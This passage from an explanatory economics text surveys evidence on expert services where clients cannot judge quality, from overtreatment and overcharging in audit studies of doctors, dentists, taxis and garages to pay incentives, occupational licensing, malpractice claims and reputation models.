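Each of 113 doctors saw two actors posing as patients with a mild cough after a cold, no fever and a clear chest. The recommended treatment is symptom relief at most. On ordinary visits, 99 per cent of patients got at least one drug that would do nothing for them, though this is less alarming than it sounds because it includes probiotics and antihistamines. More troubling, 71 per cent got antibiotics, which also encourage resistant bacteria.

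After hearing what treatment was needed, the other actor asked the doctor for a prescription to take to a pharmacy. If the doctor agreed, he no longer paid for the drugs. The number of drugs and the share of patients getting antibiotics did not change, but the drugs were worth 37 per cent more. Lagarde and Blaauw call this "benevolent provider moral hazard". "Benevolent" means only that the doctor doesn't profit from the drugs. He doesn't pay for them either, so he has no financial reason to look for cheaper ones.

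A South African ethics committee required the doctors' consent, so they knew that fake patients would come some time in the next six months. Only 36 per cent of eligible doctors agreed to take part. Both facts should, if anything, have made the results look better than normal practice, which makes the antibiotic rate more striking. Only four of the doctors later reported suspecting that a patient was fake.

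| Study | Test | How often experts failed | What changed the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottschalk and colleagues | 180 dentists in Zurich | 28% recommended unnecessary fillings | Fewer for a richer-looking patient on ordinary visits; more from dentists with free appointments |
| Balafoutas and colleagues | 348 taxi rides in Athens | 11% overcharged; about 45% took at least a short detour | Ignorance of the route led to longer detours; being foreign led to more overcharging |
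| Balafoutas and colleagues | 400 taxi rides in Athens | Only the difference matters here | Overcharging 17% likelier when an employer paid |
| Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter | Computer repairs in Austria | Mostly invented working time | Higher bills when an insurer paid |
| Schneider | 51 garage visits in the US | Over half of repairs unnecessary; 3 visits with overcharging | More repairs at garages with free capacity |
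| Rasch and Waibel | 134 garages in Germany | 4.5% billed for repairs not done | Possibly financial trouble, but only six cases |
| Currie, Lin and colleagues | Chinese hospitals | 64% prescribed needless antibiotics | 39% when the patient seemed informed |
| Lu | Chinese hospitals | Only the difference matters here | Dearer drugs for the insured, if the doctor got a kickback |
| Lagarde and Blaauw | 226 visits to 113 doctors in Johannesburg | 99% gave an unnecessary drug; 71% antibiotics | Drugs worth 37% more when the doctor didn't pay |

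### Unnecessary work is commoner than false bills

In field audits, garages and taxi drivers overcharged in about 5 to 11 per cent of cases, while unnecessary treatment ranged from 28 per cent of cases among dentists to almost all cases among patients with a cough. This is nearly the reverse of the laboratory results, in which players overcharged constantly but rarely overtreated.

A likely explanation is that a false bill can get an expert into trouble. An Athens driver can in principle lose his licence for it. Unnecessary work is much easier to defend, because the expert can always say he was being careful. The computer repairs fit this explanation too. Those shops did overcharge, but mainly for working time, which a customer can't check afterwards.

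This can only be a guess, because the trades differ in so many other ways. It also means that a low rate of proven fraud is weak evidence of how much unnecessary work a profession does.

### Does it help to seem informed?

Seeming informed helped the Chinese patients a great deal but hardly helped the Zurich patient, probably because of what each could know. "Antibiotics don't work on flu" is a general rule that a student can learn in a minute and a doctor can't easily dispute. Whether a shadow on an x-ray needs a filling is a judgement about one tooth, and a dentist who hears that a website disagrees can reply that he has examined the tooth himself.

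In computer repair too, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues found that telling a shop about another expert's opinion neither made a successful repair more likely nor lowered the average price. Balafoutas, writing about the taxi study, advised patients to mention a fictitious doctor in the family and car owners to memorise some technical terms. This may work when the expert believes the client could detect cheating, but the Zurich and computer-repair results suggest that experts often don't believe this.

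Taxi drivers, computer shops and Chinese hospitals exploited clients more when someone else was paying. Lagarde and Blaauw found no such effect among South African doctors, though their sample was too small to rule one out.

### Profit, error or a wish to please

Profit is clearly the motive in some of these cases. Taxi drivers who apply the night tariff only to English-speaking passengers are very unlikely to be doing it by accident, and the doctors in Lu's study responded to patients' insurance only when they received a share of the sale.

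The dentists are harder to judge. The four advisers thought the case left almost no room for error, but they were helping to design the test, and 50 of their colleagues reached a different conclusion. Liu, Rasch, Schwarz and Waibel (2025), in *The role of diagnostic ability in markets for expert services*, list dentists among the experts whose diagnostic errors researchers have studied. Between them, the 50 proposed fillings in 13 different teeth, whereas dentists who were only over-cautious should have chosen the same ones. The patient's two even smaller spots of decay and a harmless shadow under an old filling can hardly account for 13 teeth, so some dentists were either careless or inventing problems. Gottschalk and colleagues argue that error alone wouldn't depend on whether the patient wore a suit. This is a fair point, but it rests on the same eight visits.

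Schneider likewise admitted that he couldn't rule out incompetence, and a cautious mechanic may replace a part early believing it will soon fail.

Other overtreatment seems to come from a wish to please patients, or at least to avoid an argument. In Bamako, Mali, 58 per cent of patients who had tested negative for malaria still received malaria drugs, according to VoxEU's *Patients and providers overuse prescription drugs*, and doctors there often said that patients pressed them for treatment. The South African actors all left with drugs, though they hadn't asked for any. Their doctors may have assumed that patients who pay for a consultation expect to leave with medicine. Pleasing patients may still serve the doctor's interests, since a disappointed patient may go elsewhere next time, but it doesn't fit the simple profit motive of the basic model, because the doctor loses money on each extra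 drug.

Money still influenced which drugs these doctors chose. They prescribed about as many drugs whether they or the patient paid, but when they paid, they chose cheap generics, often bought in bulk and repacked in small plastic bags. When the patient was going to pay at a pharmacy, they more often chose branded drugs from manufacturers in rich countries. Some may have done so because they thought that a patient who asked for a pharmacy wanted better-looking drugs, or that pharmacies didn't stock the cheap ones.

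## Do doctors' treatment choices follow their pay?

Doctors tend to provide more of whatever pays them better. In the United States, they provided more care in regions where a public insurer had raised its fees. In China, hospitals that could no longer profit from drugs prescribed fewer of them and performed more surgery. It is much harder to show that patients would have refused the extra care if they had known as much as their doctors.

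Economists use the term physician-induced demand for care that a doctor provides because it benefits her and that a fully informed patient would have declined. The idea goes back to the economist Robert Evans in 1974. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) cites a stricter definition by Thomas McGuire, under which the doctor must act against her own view of the patient's best interests. By that definition, a surgeon who sincerely overrates a lucrative operation doesn't induce demand, even though her patients still have unnecessary surgery.

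### Why induced demand is hard to prove

Outside an audit study, researchers would have to compare the treatment each patient got with the one that patient would have chosen if perfectly informed, but nobody records that choice. A high rate of surgery may mean that patients are sicker, that they want surgery, or that local doctors are in the habit of operating.

Habit alone explains many treatment choices. *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes* (Currie, MacLeod and Musen, 2025) reviews research showing that about two thirds of a typical doctor's antipsychotic prescriptions are for a single drug, and that the favoured drug varies between doctors. It also covers a study of "cowboys", doctors who recommend more aggressive treatment than guidelines support. Areas with more cowboys spent considerably more on heart attack patients, who were no more likely to survive. These doctors may like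 the income, but they may also just believe in aggressive treatment.

Patients' preferences aren't independent evidence either, because they depend partly on what the doctor tells them. In an experiment with imaginary cases, *Subtle Differences in Physician Communication and Substantial Impacts on Patient Decision‐Making* found that small changes in a doctor's wording affected people's willingness to have a CT scan of little medical value.

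Even if doctors provide more treatment after their fees rise, that doesn't prove inducement. An honest doctor might respond to better pay by opening an evening clinic for patients who had been waiting. The most informative studies therefore examine what the patient knows as well as what the doctor earns.

### A doctor who cares about both money and the patient

Economists usually assume that doctors care about their patients as well as their income. Suppose surgery would leave a patient better off than drugs by an amount U, which is negative if drugs would be better. The doctor earns F more by operating, and gives the patient's benefit a weight of α relative to her own income. She operates if

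α × U + F > 0.

If F is $100 and α is 0.5, she operates on everyone except patients who would end up more than $200 worse off. For a doctor with an α of 2, the cutoff would be $50. Both doctors operate on patients who clearly need surgery and don't operate on those it would badly harm, so money only affects the cases in between. If F is negative, for instance because the operation comes out of the doctor's own budget, she undertreats. If F is −$100, the first doctor withholds surgery from patients who would gain up to $200.

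Johnson and Rehavi's model adds the patient's knowledge. Informed patients refuse surgery they don't need and resent the doctor for suggesting it, while uninformed patients agree to anything. The doctor can only guess which kind she is treating. If surgery is right for patients whose need is at least z, then in the simplest version she recommends it to everyone whose need is at least

z − (1 − p) × π / 2p,

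where p is the chance that the patient is informed and π is the extra profit. Say the correct threshold is 50 and the profit is worth 20 points on the same scale. She lowers the threshold to 20 if the patient has a one in four chance of being informed, to 40 if the chance is one in two, and only to about 49 if it is nine in ten. So the doctor's pay should matter least for the patients who know most.

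### New boundaries in Medicare

Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, scores each service by the resources it takes. It sets the doctor's pay by multiplying that score by a national rate and an adjustment for local costs. In 1997 it cut the number of regions for this adjustment from 210 to 89. Pay rose in some counties, mostly rural ones, and fell in others, for reasons unrelated to changes in patients' health.

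Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, used these changes to estimate that 2 per cent more pay leads doctors to provide about 3 per cent more care in the long run (an elasticity of about 1.5). Suppose the doctors in a county provide 1,000 units of care at $40 each, for $40,000. If Medicare raises the rate to $40.80, they eventually provide 1,030 units and collect $42,024, about 5 per cent more. Government budget forecasters had assumed the opposite, that doctors would make up for 30 to 50 per cent of a pay cut by providing more care.

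The response took several years and came mainly from more intensive services. It was strongest for elective procedures such as cataract surgery, while cancer procedures and dialysis hardly changed, as the simple model predicts. Patients with heart disease also got more care when pay rose, but Clemens and Gottlieb found no significant effect on deaths, hospital stays or heart attacks, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

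These results show that pay changes what doctors do, but they provide little evidence about inducement. A patient may be glad to have had a cataract operation that the doctor wouldn't have found worthwhile at the old rate.

Extra treatment is more suspicious when it follows a fall in doctors' income. American obstetricians lost income in the 1970s because women were having fewer babies. According to a 1996 study by Jonathan Gruber and Maria Owings, a 5 per cent fall in their income raised the caesarean rate by 1 percentage point. Fewer births are no medical reason to deliver a larger share of babies by surgery.

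### When the mother is a doctor

Johnson and Rehavi also studied caesareans. American obstetricians typically earned a few hundred dollars more for a caesarean than for a vaginal delivery, although the operation takes less time on average. A woman in labour also has little chance to get a second opinion. Johnson and Rehavi matched Californian birth records from 1996 to 2005 with the state's register of doctors and found 3,286 first-time mothers who were physicians. They compared these women with more than half a million other mothers from families with at least one college-educated parent, adjusting for age, medical risks and other differences.

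Physician mothers were about 10 per cent less likely than other mothers to have a caesarean, and their choice of hospital or obstetrician explained only about a quarter of the difference. In California, the whole difference came from operations that doctors decided on after labour had begun, when guidelines are vaguer and there is less time to think. In Texas, where the researchers knew the mothers' specialties, physicians in fields relevant to childbirth or surgery had caesarean rates about 4 percentage points below other women's, compared with only about 1 point for physicians in less relevant fields.

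The researchers also compared different kinds of pay. About 15 per cent of Californian births took place in hospitals owned by a health insurer, where nearly all doctors earned a salary and medical groups that stayed under budget received extra money. Among mothers who were not physicians, the caesarean rate was almost 5 percentage points lower there than elsewhere, after adjustment. Physician mothers had about the same rate in both settings, but this estimate is rough because only 520 of them gave birth in the insurer's hospitals.

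Outside those hospitals, physician mothers also had fewer serious tears and infections, and their babies did at least as well as other mothers' babies. If the other mothers had needed their extra caesareans, the physicians would probably have done worse with fewer.

Currie and colleagues point out that it isn't clear why pay made no difference to physician mothers. The mothers may have resisted unnecessary surgery, or their obstetricians may have been reluctant to suggest it to a fellow doctor. The differences between specialties suggest that knowledge mattered, but an anaesthetist or obstetrician is also more likely to know the person delivering her baby.

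### Knowledge, friends and rank in Changsha

In *The VIP Effect in Medicine*, Gong, Xiang and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations using insurance records from Changsha, a provincial capital in central China. For decades, China let public hospitals sell drugs at 15 per cent above cost. Bonuses, usually linked to the revenue a doctor brought in, could make up three quarters of a doctor's income, so doctors profited from prescribing. The government then abolished the markup, which ended at most of Changsha's public hospitals in 2016. It let hospitals make up about 80 per cent of the lost revenue by charging more for other services. The reform didn't apply to private hospitals, so the researchers used them as a comparison.

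The researchers looked at hospital stays for orthopaedic problems, where doctors can often choose between drugs and surgery. They knew where each patient worked, and classed anyone employed in healthcare as an insider.

After the reform, ordinary patients in public hospitals got about three fewer drugs per stay than expected from the trend in private hospitals, a fall of roughly a third. They also had 74 per cent more surgical procedures, 29 per cent more diagnostic tests and about 28 per cent more scans. Insiders' treatment hardly changed. Overall, the reform raised the cost of an ordinary patient's stay by 1,578 yuan, or 28.9 per cent, relative to an insider's.

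Ordinary patients' health didn't measurably improve. Their death rate within 30 days was unchanged, and slightly more of them were readmitted to hospital. These are crude measures for orthopaedic patients, because neither would show that someone's knee hurt less. Patients are unlikely to have caused the change in treatment, since they took fewer drugs even though drugs had become cheaper for them. There was also no sign that the mix of patients at public hospitals had changed.

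To find out what protected insiders, Gong and colleagues compared pairs of patient groups that differed mainly in one respect. The table shows how much more the cost of a stay rose for the less privileged group in each pair.

| Groups compared | Main difference | All patients | Patients treated both before and after the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients and staff of other hospitals | Knowledge | 1,123 yuan | 206 yuan (not significant) |
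| Staff of other hospitals and staff of the treating hospital | Social ties | 890 yuan | 1,288 yuan |
| Junior and senior staff of the treating hospital | Rank | Not significant | Not significant |

Among all patients, knowledge and social ties were about equally important. Rank had little effect on costs, though surgery increased more among junior staff than senior staff. Among patients hospitalized both before and after the reform, the advantage of knowledge nearly disappeared. Gong and colleagues suggest that ordinary patients learn how hospitals work by staying in them, but don't gain the social ties that a doctor's colleagues have.

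The comparisons are imperfect because "knowledge" here includes knowing how hospitals work as well as knowing medicine, and because staff of other hospitals may have friends at the one that treats them. Insiders might also differ from other people in education and income. When the researchers compared insiders with teachers, the effects were similar, though somewhat smaller for costs and non-drug care. They found the same pattern in four other groups of diseases, including cancers. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a method that better accounts for the hospitals' different starting dates put the extra cost at 3,010 yuan, almost twice the main estimate.

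### How far a sceptical patient will follow

In Johnson and Rehavi's model, patients either know exactly what they need or agree to anything. Many real patients are somewhere in between. They know that surgeons earn money from surgery and take this into account when a surgeon recommends it. Jia Xiang, one of the Changsha researchers, modelled such patients in *Physicians as Persuaders* (2019; final version 2026), a study of another Chinese city. Xiang assumed that patients follow a recommendation only if patients who receive it benefit on average.

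Suppose surgery costs each patient $1,000 and is worth $3,000 to 4 patients out of 100 and $500 to the other 96. The four who need it gain $2,000 each, and anyone else who has it loses $500. If the doctor recommends surgery to those four and 16 others, their gains and losses both total $8,000, so a patient who can't tell which group he is in has no reason to refuse. If she recommends it to one more patient who doesn't need it, the losses exceed the gains, and patients should stop believing her.

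Now suppose better insurance cuts the patient's cost to $750. The four patients who need surgery gain $2,250 each and the others lose only $250, so the doctor can recommend surgery to 36 patients who don't need it. Insurance makes patients less suspicious because they have less to lose. In Xiang's full model the doctor also cares about her patients, so she may recommend fewer unnecessary surgeries than their suspicion would allow.

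The data covered 10,596 hospital stays for neck arthritis, for which surgery is usually optional. The reform that ended the drug markup also raised surgery prices by 30 per cent. In the affected hospitals, the share of stays that included surgery rose by 11 percentage points from about 4 per cent, with no clear change in readmissions. The effect was one and a half times as large for patients with better insurance.

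Xiang estimates that nearly half of the patients who had surgery would have declined it if they had known what their doctors knew. In the model, fully informing patients would lead to the same treatment decisions as removing doctors' financial incentive.

The "nearly half" figure depends on the model, because nobody observed what these patients would have chosen. The model also assumes that doctors know exactly how much surgery would help each patient, but the medical evidence on surgery for neck arthritis is mixed. Some doctors may have sincerely come to favour surgery more once it paid better, like the advisers in the experiment by Gneezy and colleagues. The model did pass one outside test. It predicted that surgery would rise by 18 to 23 per cent if doctors received all the revenue they generated instead of a fifth, and a change of this kind elsewhere in China raised it by 21 per cent.

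### Some doctors care more than others

Researchers can try to measure α, the weight that a doctor gives to other people's benefit in the simple model. In *The role of physician altruism in the physician-industry relationship*, by Huang, Li and Basu, 267 American primary care doctors and cardiologists divided money between themselves and an anonymous stranger 25 times, at varying exchange rates. One round was for real money. The researchers classed doctors as altruistic only if they clearly put more weight on the stranger's money than on their own, which 48 (18 per cent) did. The other 82 per cent included doctors who valued the stranger's money as much as their own, so they weren't all selfish.

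The researchers then looked up what drug companies had given these doctors between 2014 and 2019, including meals, travel and speaking fees. Sixty-nine per cent of the altruistic doctors and 82 per cent of the others received at least one payment. After adjustment for age, specialty and other traits, the others received $1,775 (111 per cent) more a year than the altruistic doctors. The unadjusted difference was about $1,230 and not statistically significant.

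The two groups also seemed to respond differently to payments. In the year after a company first paid doctors in connection with a drug, the less altruistic doctors' prescriptions of that drug cost Medicare about $1,650 more than expected, while the altruistic doctors' prescriptions cost about $3,430 less than expected. The increase remained when the researchers allowed for trends that had begun before the payment, but the decrease was no longer significant. With only 48 altruistic doctors, I wouldn't conclude that payments lead them to prescribe less of a drug.

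The groups differed most over diabetes drugs and blood thinners, many of which have close substitutes. They behaved much alike for heart drugs, some of which have few substitutes, perhaps because company representatives sometimes have useful things to tell doctors. Giving money to a stranger is not the same as treating a patient well, but the results still suggest that doctors with the same training differ a good deal in how easily money influences them. Patients would find it hard to tell which kind of doctor they have, because altruism had little to do with a doctor's age, sex or specialty.

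### Doctors get unnecessary care too

If patients' ignorance were the main cause of poor treatment, doctors should get much better treatment than other patients. Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2019) tested this in *Is Great Information Good Enough?*, using the records of nearly 35,000 American military doctors. They compared the care these doctors received with the care other officers received on the same bases, and made the same comparison for their families.

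The comparison covered tests and treatments on which the medical profession largely agrees. For example, a chest x-ray before eye surgery is nearly always pointless, while most people with cardiovascular disease should take a statin. Doctors received somewhat less pointless care than other officers, but the difference was usually less than a fifth of the gap between the other officers' care and the guidelines. Doctors received recommended care about as often as other officers, or slightly more often.

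Caesareans were a partial exception. When the researchers left out births where the doctor has less choice, such as twins and breech births, physician mothers had about 15 per cent fewer caesareans than other officers, which fits Johnson and Rehavi's finding. Patients may be more willing to argue about major surgery than about a blood test. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, Frakes and colleagues suggested that even very well-informed patients generally defer to the doctor treating them.

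Unnecessary care persists even when doctors aren't paid for each service. *Evaluation of Low-Value Diagnostic Testing for 4 Common Conditions* found that pointless tests were common in the US Veterans Health Administration, which doesn't pay doctors that way. Habit and caution probably explain much of this.

### What salaries and fixed payments do

A salary or a fixed sum per patient removes the reward for unnecessary treatment, but it can reward doctors for doing too little. Ordinary mothers in the insurer-owned Californian hospitals had fewer caesareans but more complications. Serious tears were 3.4 percentage points more common than elsewhere, and heavy bleeding after birth 1.8 points more common. Some women might accept these risks to avoid major surgery, but physician mothers in the same hospitals avoided the extra bleeding, which suggests that some ordinary mothers would have been better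 off with more treatment.

Other evidence is more favourable to fixed payments. Currie and colleagues cite a study by Yu Ding and Chenyuan Liu in which providers who received a fixed sum per patient used 12 per cent fewer resources, mainly by cutting physical therapy and tests, without worse results. The real reduction may be smaller, because these providers have less reason to record services that don't bring in money.

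Fixed payments can also affect diagnosis. When South Carolina moved doctors who treated poor children from fee-for-service to fixed payments, it paid more for children with certain chronic conditions and penalised doctors who screened too few children for them. Diagnoses of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) rose by about 12 per cent and of asthma by 8 per cent, but emergency visits and hospital stays did not change. The payment records can't show whether doctors were diagnosing healthy children or finding illnesses that others had missed.

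Doctors also have interests that no payment scheme removes. In one Spanish hospital, women who gave birth between 11 p.m. and 4 a.m. were more likely to have an unplanned caesarean, although they were medically much like women who gave birth at other times. Currie and colleagues suggest this happened because the obstetricians on duty wanted to go back to bed.

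## What do licences, ethical codes and reputation achieve?

Licences, ethical codes, lawsuits and reputation protect clients to some extent, mainly against incompetence and visible harm. They do much less to prevent unnecessary work that goes well, which was the most common problem in the audit studies. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* (Haupt, 2019) describes licensing, malpractice liability and professional ethics as parts of one legal framework meant to let clients rely on advice they can't assess.

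### The case for licensing, and the case against

A licence is a legal permission to practise, usually granted to people who have completed training and passed an exam. About one in five employed American adults has one. The typical country licenses roughly a quarter of its workforce, according to the Cato Institute's *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, which covers 44 countries.

The dentists in Zurich and the doctors in Johannesburg all had licences. Examiners can test what an applicant knows on exam day, but not what he will do years later with a patient who believes whatever he says.

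Even so, a licence may keep good practitioners in the market. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of poor, fair and excellent practitioners, whose work is worth 20, 60 and 100 to a client. In other jobs they could earn 10, 50 and 75. Clients can't tell them apart, so they pay what the average practitioner is worth. If everyone practises, the average is 60, and the excellent ones leave for jobs that pay 75. The average then drops to 40, so the fair ones leave too.

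| Who may practise | Who does | Price | Total gain from one practitioner of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Poor | 20 | 10 |
| Fair and excellent | Fair and excellent | 80 | 35 |
| Excellent only | Excellent | 100 | 25 |

The gain is the value of the work minus what the practitioners could have earned elsewhere. Barring the poor practitioners more than triples the gain. Barring the fair ones as well reduces it, but the excellent practitioners would favour that because they would earn 100 instead of 80. The economist Hayne Leland concluded in 1979 that minimum standards can help when clients can't judge quality, but that a profession that sets its own standards will probably set them too high. Leland's argument assumes that better practitioners have better alternative jobs. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, found that licensing is not always desirable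 when that assumption changes.

Milton Friedman thought voluntary certificates would be better than licences. Clients who wanted a certified doctor could choose one, and others could pay less for someone without a certificate. This works for clients who know which of their problems need an expert, but many don't.

### Did licences improve the work?

The best evidence that licensing can help comes from American midwives. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) covers the years from 1900 to 1940, when 22 states and at least a dozen municipalities began to license midwives. Some states required a diploma and an exam, while Mississippi only judged applicants on things like character and cleanliness. Licensing reduced deaths among mothers by 7 to 8 per cent. About 700 mothers died per 100,000 births early in the century, so this meant roughly 50 fewer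 deaths per 100,000 births. The laws didn't seem to affect deaths from tetanus or from infections unrelated to childbirth, which suggests that the fall wasn't just due to better hygiene everywhere.

The same story fits the cartel theory quite well. Doctors competed with midwives, blamed them for fatal infections and often wanted to abolish midwifery. Yet studies at the time found that mothers attended by doctors, whom most states already licensed, died at higher rates than those attended by trained midwives. Doctors overused forceps and carried infections from other patients. The laws saved lives even though the people who campaigned for them had something to gain and a poor record of their own.

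*Physicians' Occupational Licensing and the Quantity-Quality Trade-Off* (Atal, Larroucau and colleagues, 2025) found that patients in Chile did worse when doctors had lower scores on the licensing exam, so the exam measures something that matters. It also found that having more doctors reduced deaths, so a stricter pass mark can harm patients too, by reducing the number of doctors. In the United States, *Does Universal Occupational Licensing Recognition Improve Patient Access?* (Oh and Kleiner, 2025) found that the share of people with a personal doctor or other healthcare provider rose by 6 percentage points when states recognised licences from elsewhere.

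The results are worse for less dangerous occupations. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) compared occupations that only some states license, such as dental assistants, who need a licence in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. Licensing raised wages by 15 per cent and reduced employment by 29 per cent. Clients were willing to pay more for licensed work, but only enough to offset about 80 per cent of the price increase. Overall, licensing reduced the value that the occupation created for workers and clients by about 12 per cent.

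This doesn't settle much about doctors and lawyers, since every state licenses them. Kleiner and Soltas found that clients valued licences more in occupations that more states license. Extrapolating from this, they expect licensing to do more good than harm in occupations that every state licenses.

Their method also has a weakness that matters a great deal for credence goods: it measures quality by what clients will pay, and clients who can't judge the work may not know what better training is worth. Kleiner and Soltas acknowledge this problem but assume it doesn't arise. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024), a study of an online platform for home improvements, has a similar problem. It found that where licensing was stricter, prices were higher and customers were no more satisfied. But it measured satisfaction by reviews and repeat use, and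 a customer can judge an electrician's manners and the look of the new sockets but not the wiring behind them.

A better test uses an outside examiner. In 2000 Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared the teeth of new US Air Force recruits and found that those from states with stricter licensing of dentists did not have healthier teeth. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, quotes an Obama administration report in which stricter licensing improved quality in only 2 of 12 studies. These results are compatible with those for midwives, because most modern studies compare strict licensing with slightly laxer licensing, whereas the midwifery laws introduced rules where there had been none. The first basic requirement probably brings most of the benefit, and later ones mostly raise prices.

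### Can a profession teach people to be honest?

If experts sincerely want to serve their clients, it matters much less that nobody can check their work. In 1939 the sociologist Talcott Parsons argued that professions bring their members close to this attitude, though not by attracting better people. In his view, doctors want success as much as shopkeepers do, but they achieve it by earning the respect of colleagues, who look down on anyone who openly chases money.

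Later sociologists were more critical. Eliot Freidson argued in *Profession of Medicine* (1970) that doctors had persuaded the state to let them judge themselves, and that they did so leniently. In a large medical practice he studied, doctors who distrusted a colleague would speak to him or quietly stop sending him patients, but rarely took formal action. This protected only the patients of doctors who knew of the problem. Magali Sarfatti Larson went further in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), treating professional training and ideals largely as a way to win a monopoly and a higher social position. The judge Richard Posner, whom Haupt cites, pointed out that medicine was a prestigious profession in medieval Italy although its practitioners could cure very little.

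Both sides could be right, because norms that began as public relations may still change what people do. Some experiments and natural experiments have tested this. Iris Kesternich, Heiner Schumacher and Joachim Winter (2015) had future doctors choose treatments that affected their own profit, the patient's benefit and the payer's cost. Reminding them of norms from the Hippocratic tradition made them put more weight on the patient and less on themselves. It also made them care less about the payer's cost, much as Arrow would have expected.

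The best evidence about real conduct comes from finance. In 2010 an American exam for investment advisers cut back its questions on rules and ethics to make room for technical material. Zachary Kowaleski, Andrew Sutherland and Felix Vetter (2020) compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who had passed the version with more ethics were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. That is a large effect for a change in an exam syllabus, and replication would be useful. The study also covers only misconduct that someone noticed, so advisers may have learned to avoid breaking rules without giving less biased advice.

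Ethical norms don't remove the effect of money. The doctors in Changsha had medical training, and they still turned to surgery when drugs stopped being profitable.

### Why so few bad doctors face a complaint

A patient who thinks a doctor has treated her badly can complain to the body that issues licences. Its staff usually ask the doctor for a reply, obtain the records and consult another doctor. If the case looks serious, there may be a hearing, which can end in anything from a reprimand to the loss of the licence. If she wants compensation, she has to sue or negotiate with the doctor's insurer. In most malpractice cases she must prove that the doctor fell below the standard of a competent colleague and that this injured her. She can't prove either herself, so her lawyer has to hire a medical expert.

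These rules miss much of what goes wrong in credence-goods markets. A patient whose unnecessary surgery goes well has no obvious injury to sue over. And when a court judges doctors by what other doctors do, a bad practice becomes legally safe once it is common enough. For example, a Johannesburg doctor who prescribes antibiotics for a simple cough is doing what his colleagues usually do.

The larger problem is that patients don't know when to complain. For the Harvard Medical Practice Study, doctors reviewed about 30,000 New York hospital records from 1984. They judged that medical care had injured 3.7 per cent of the patients, and that negligence had caused a little over a quarter of those injuries. Of 280 patients injured by negligence, 8 had filed a malpractice claim, a rate of about 1.5 per cent after adjustment for how the sample was drawn.

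Most of the claims the researchers did find came from patients whose records showed no negligent injury. This is less damning than it sounds, because a patient who knows only that the outcome was bad will often be wrong about the cause, and one reason to file a claim is to find out.

The system does better once a patient files a claim. David Studdert and colleagues (2006) had doctors review 1,452 closed malpractice claims. Patients received compensation in 73 per cent of the cases where an error had injured them and in 28 per cent of the cases without an error. The average case took about five years. Lawsuits are therefore a slow and somewhat unreliable way to judge care, but their main failing is that most bad care never leads to a claim.

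The fear of being sued also raises spending. Active-duty American soldiers can't sue over their treatment in military hospitals, but their families can. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) used this difference to estimate that immunity from lawsuits reduces spending on hospital care by about 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. Liability was perfectly enforced in the laboratory, but real patients sue only over failures they notice, so a cautious doctor protects herself by providing more care.

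### Reputation when results are visible

*Reputation in Markets*, a lecture by Wolitzky (2024), sets out the economist Bengt Holmström's optimistic theory. Nobody knows how able a worker is, so employers judge him by his output and pay him accordingly. He works hard because good results now will raise his pay later, though he tries less hard as his ability becomes well known.

The theory applies only if everyone can see the results. In *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013) tested reputation in a version of Dulleck and colleagues' 2011 game, in which clients notice undertreatment but not overcharging. Some clients saw only their own history with each expert, while others saw every client's.

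Experts cheated more when they could set their own prices. Those who had undertreated clients then offered lower prices, and clients were more willing to go back to them. Letting clients see everyone's history had no clear effect on undertreatment, and it increased overcharging when experts competed on price.

### The honest mechanic who loses all her customers

In 2003 Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki showed that reputation can even make an honest expert useless. In their model, a mechanic serves a long series of customers who each come once. Each car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which.

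Suppose a customer gains 1 from the right repair, loses 2 from the wrong one and gets nothing by staying at home. The mechanic has a 99 per cent chance of being honest, meaning that she wants exactly what the customer wants. Otherwise, she is a crook who replaces every engine. Customers can see what she did to earlier cars, but not what those cars needed.

A single customer would hire the mechanic, but when there are many customers, her record starts to matter. An honest mechanic replaces half of the engines and a crook replaces all of them, so each new engine in an unbroken run doubles the odds that she is a crook. The odds start at 1 to 99. After seven engines in a row they are 128 to 99, and customers still hire her. After eight they are 256 to 99, a 72 per cent chance that she is a crook. Hiring a crook leaves the average customer 0.5 worse off, so at that point nobody will hire her.

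Suppose an honest mechanic has had seven cars in a row that needed engines, and the eighth needs one too. If she replaces it, she gains 1 and never works again. If she does a pointless tune-up instead, she loses 2 but proves she is honest, because a crook would never do it. She then gains 1 from every later customer. If she expects more than three of them, she should do the tune-up.

The eighth customer can work out that an honest mechanic will give him a tune-up whatever is wrong with his car. That is no better for him than a crook who always replaces the engine, so he stays at home. Seven engines in a row are then enough to ruin the honest mechanic, so she has the same reason to refuse the seventh customer the engine he needs, and he stays at home too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first, so the mechanic never gets any work.

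This version assumes that customers always hire a mechanic who has proved her honesty. Without that assumption, she may get some work, but Wolitzky shows that her average gain still shrinks towards zero as she cares more about the future.

*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002) shows that this happens only under certain conditions. Clients must be free to stay away, and anything the expert does that would attract them must sometimes look like what a bad expert does. The paper suggests that consulting a doctor or a stockbroker can meet these conditions. The problem disappears if experts who always do the right thing, whatever it does to their reputation, are much more common than crooks. Professional ethics can therefore be valuable even when experts, like the mechanic in the model, aren't greedy.

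Having customers forget older repairs doesn't help much. Sperisen (2018), in *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory*, found that when customers see only recent repairs, they still stay away if they see many of them, and learn too little to be useful if they see only a few.

Real mechanics do have customers. In a laboratory experiment by Brit Grosskopf and Rajiv Sarin, which Mimra and colleagues describe, reputation always raised experts' earnings, even where theory predicted that it would hurt them. The total collapse depends on customers reasoning backwards through many steps, which people are bad at. But the temptation is realistic. A surgeon who has recommended surgery to her last six patients may hesitate to recommend it to the seventh.

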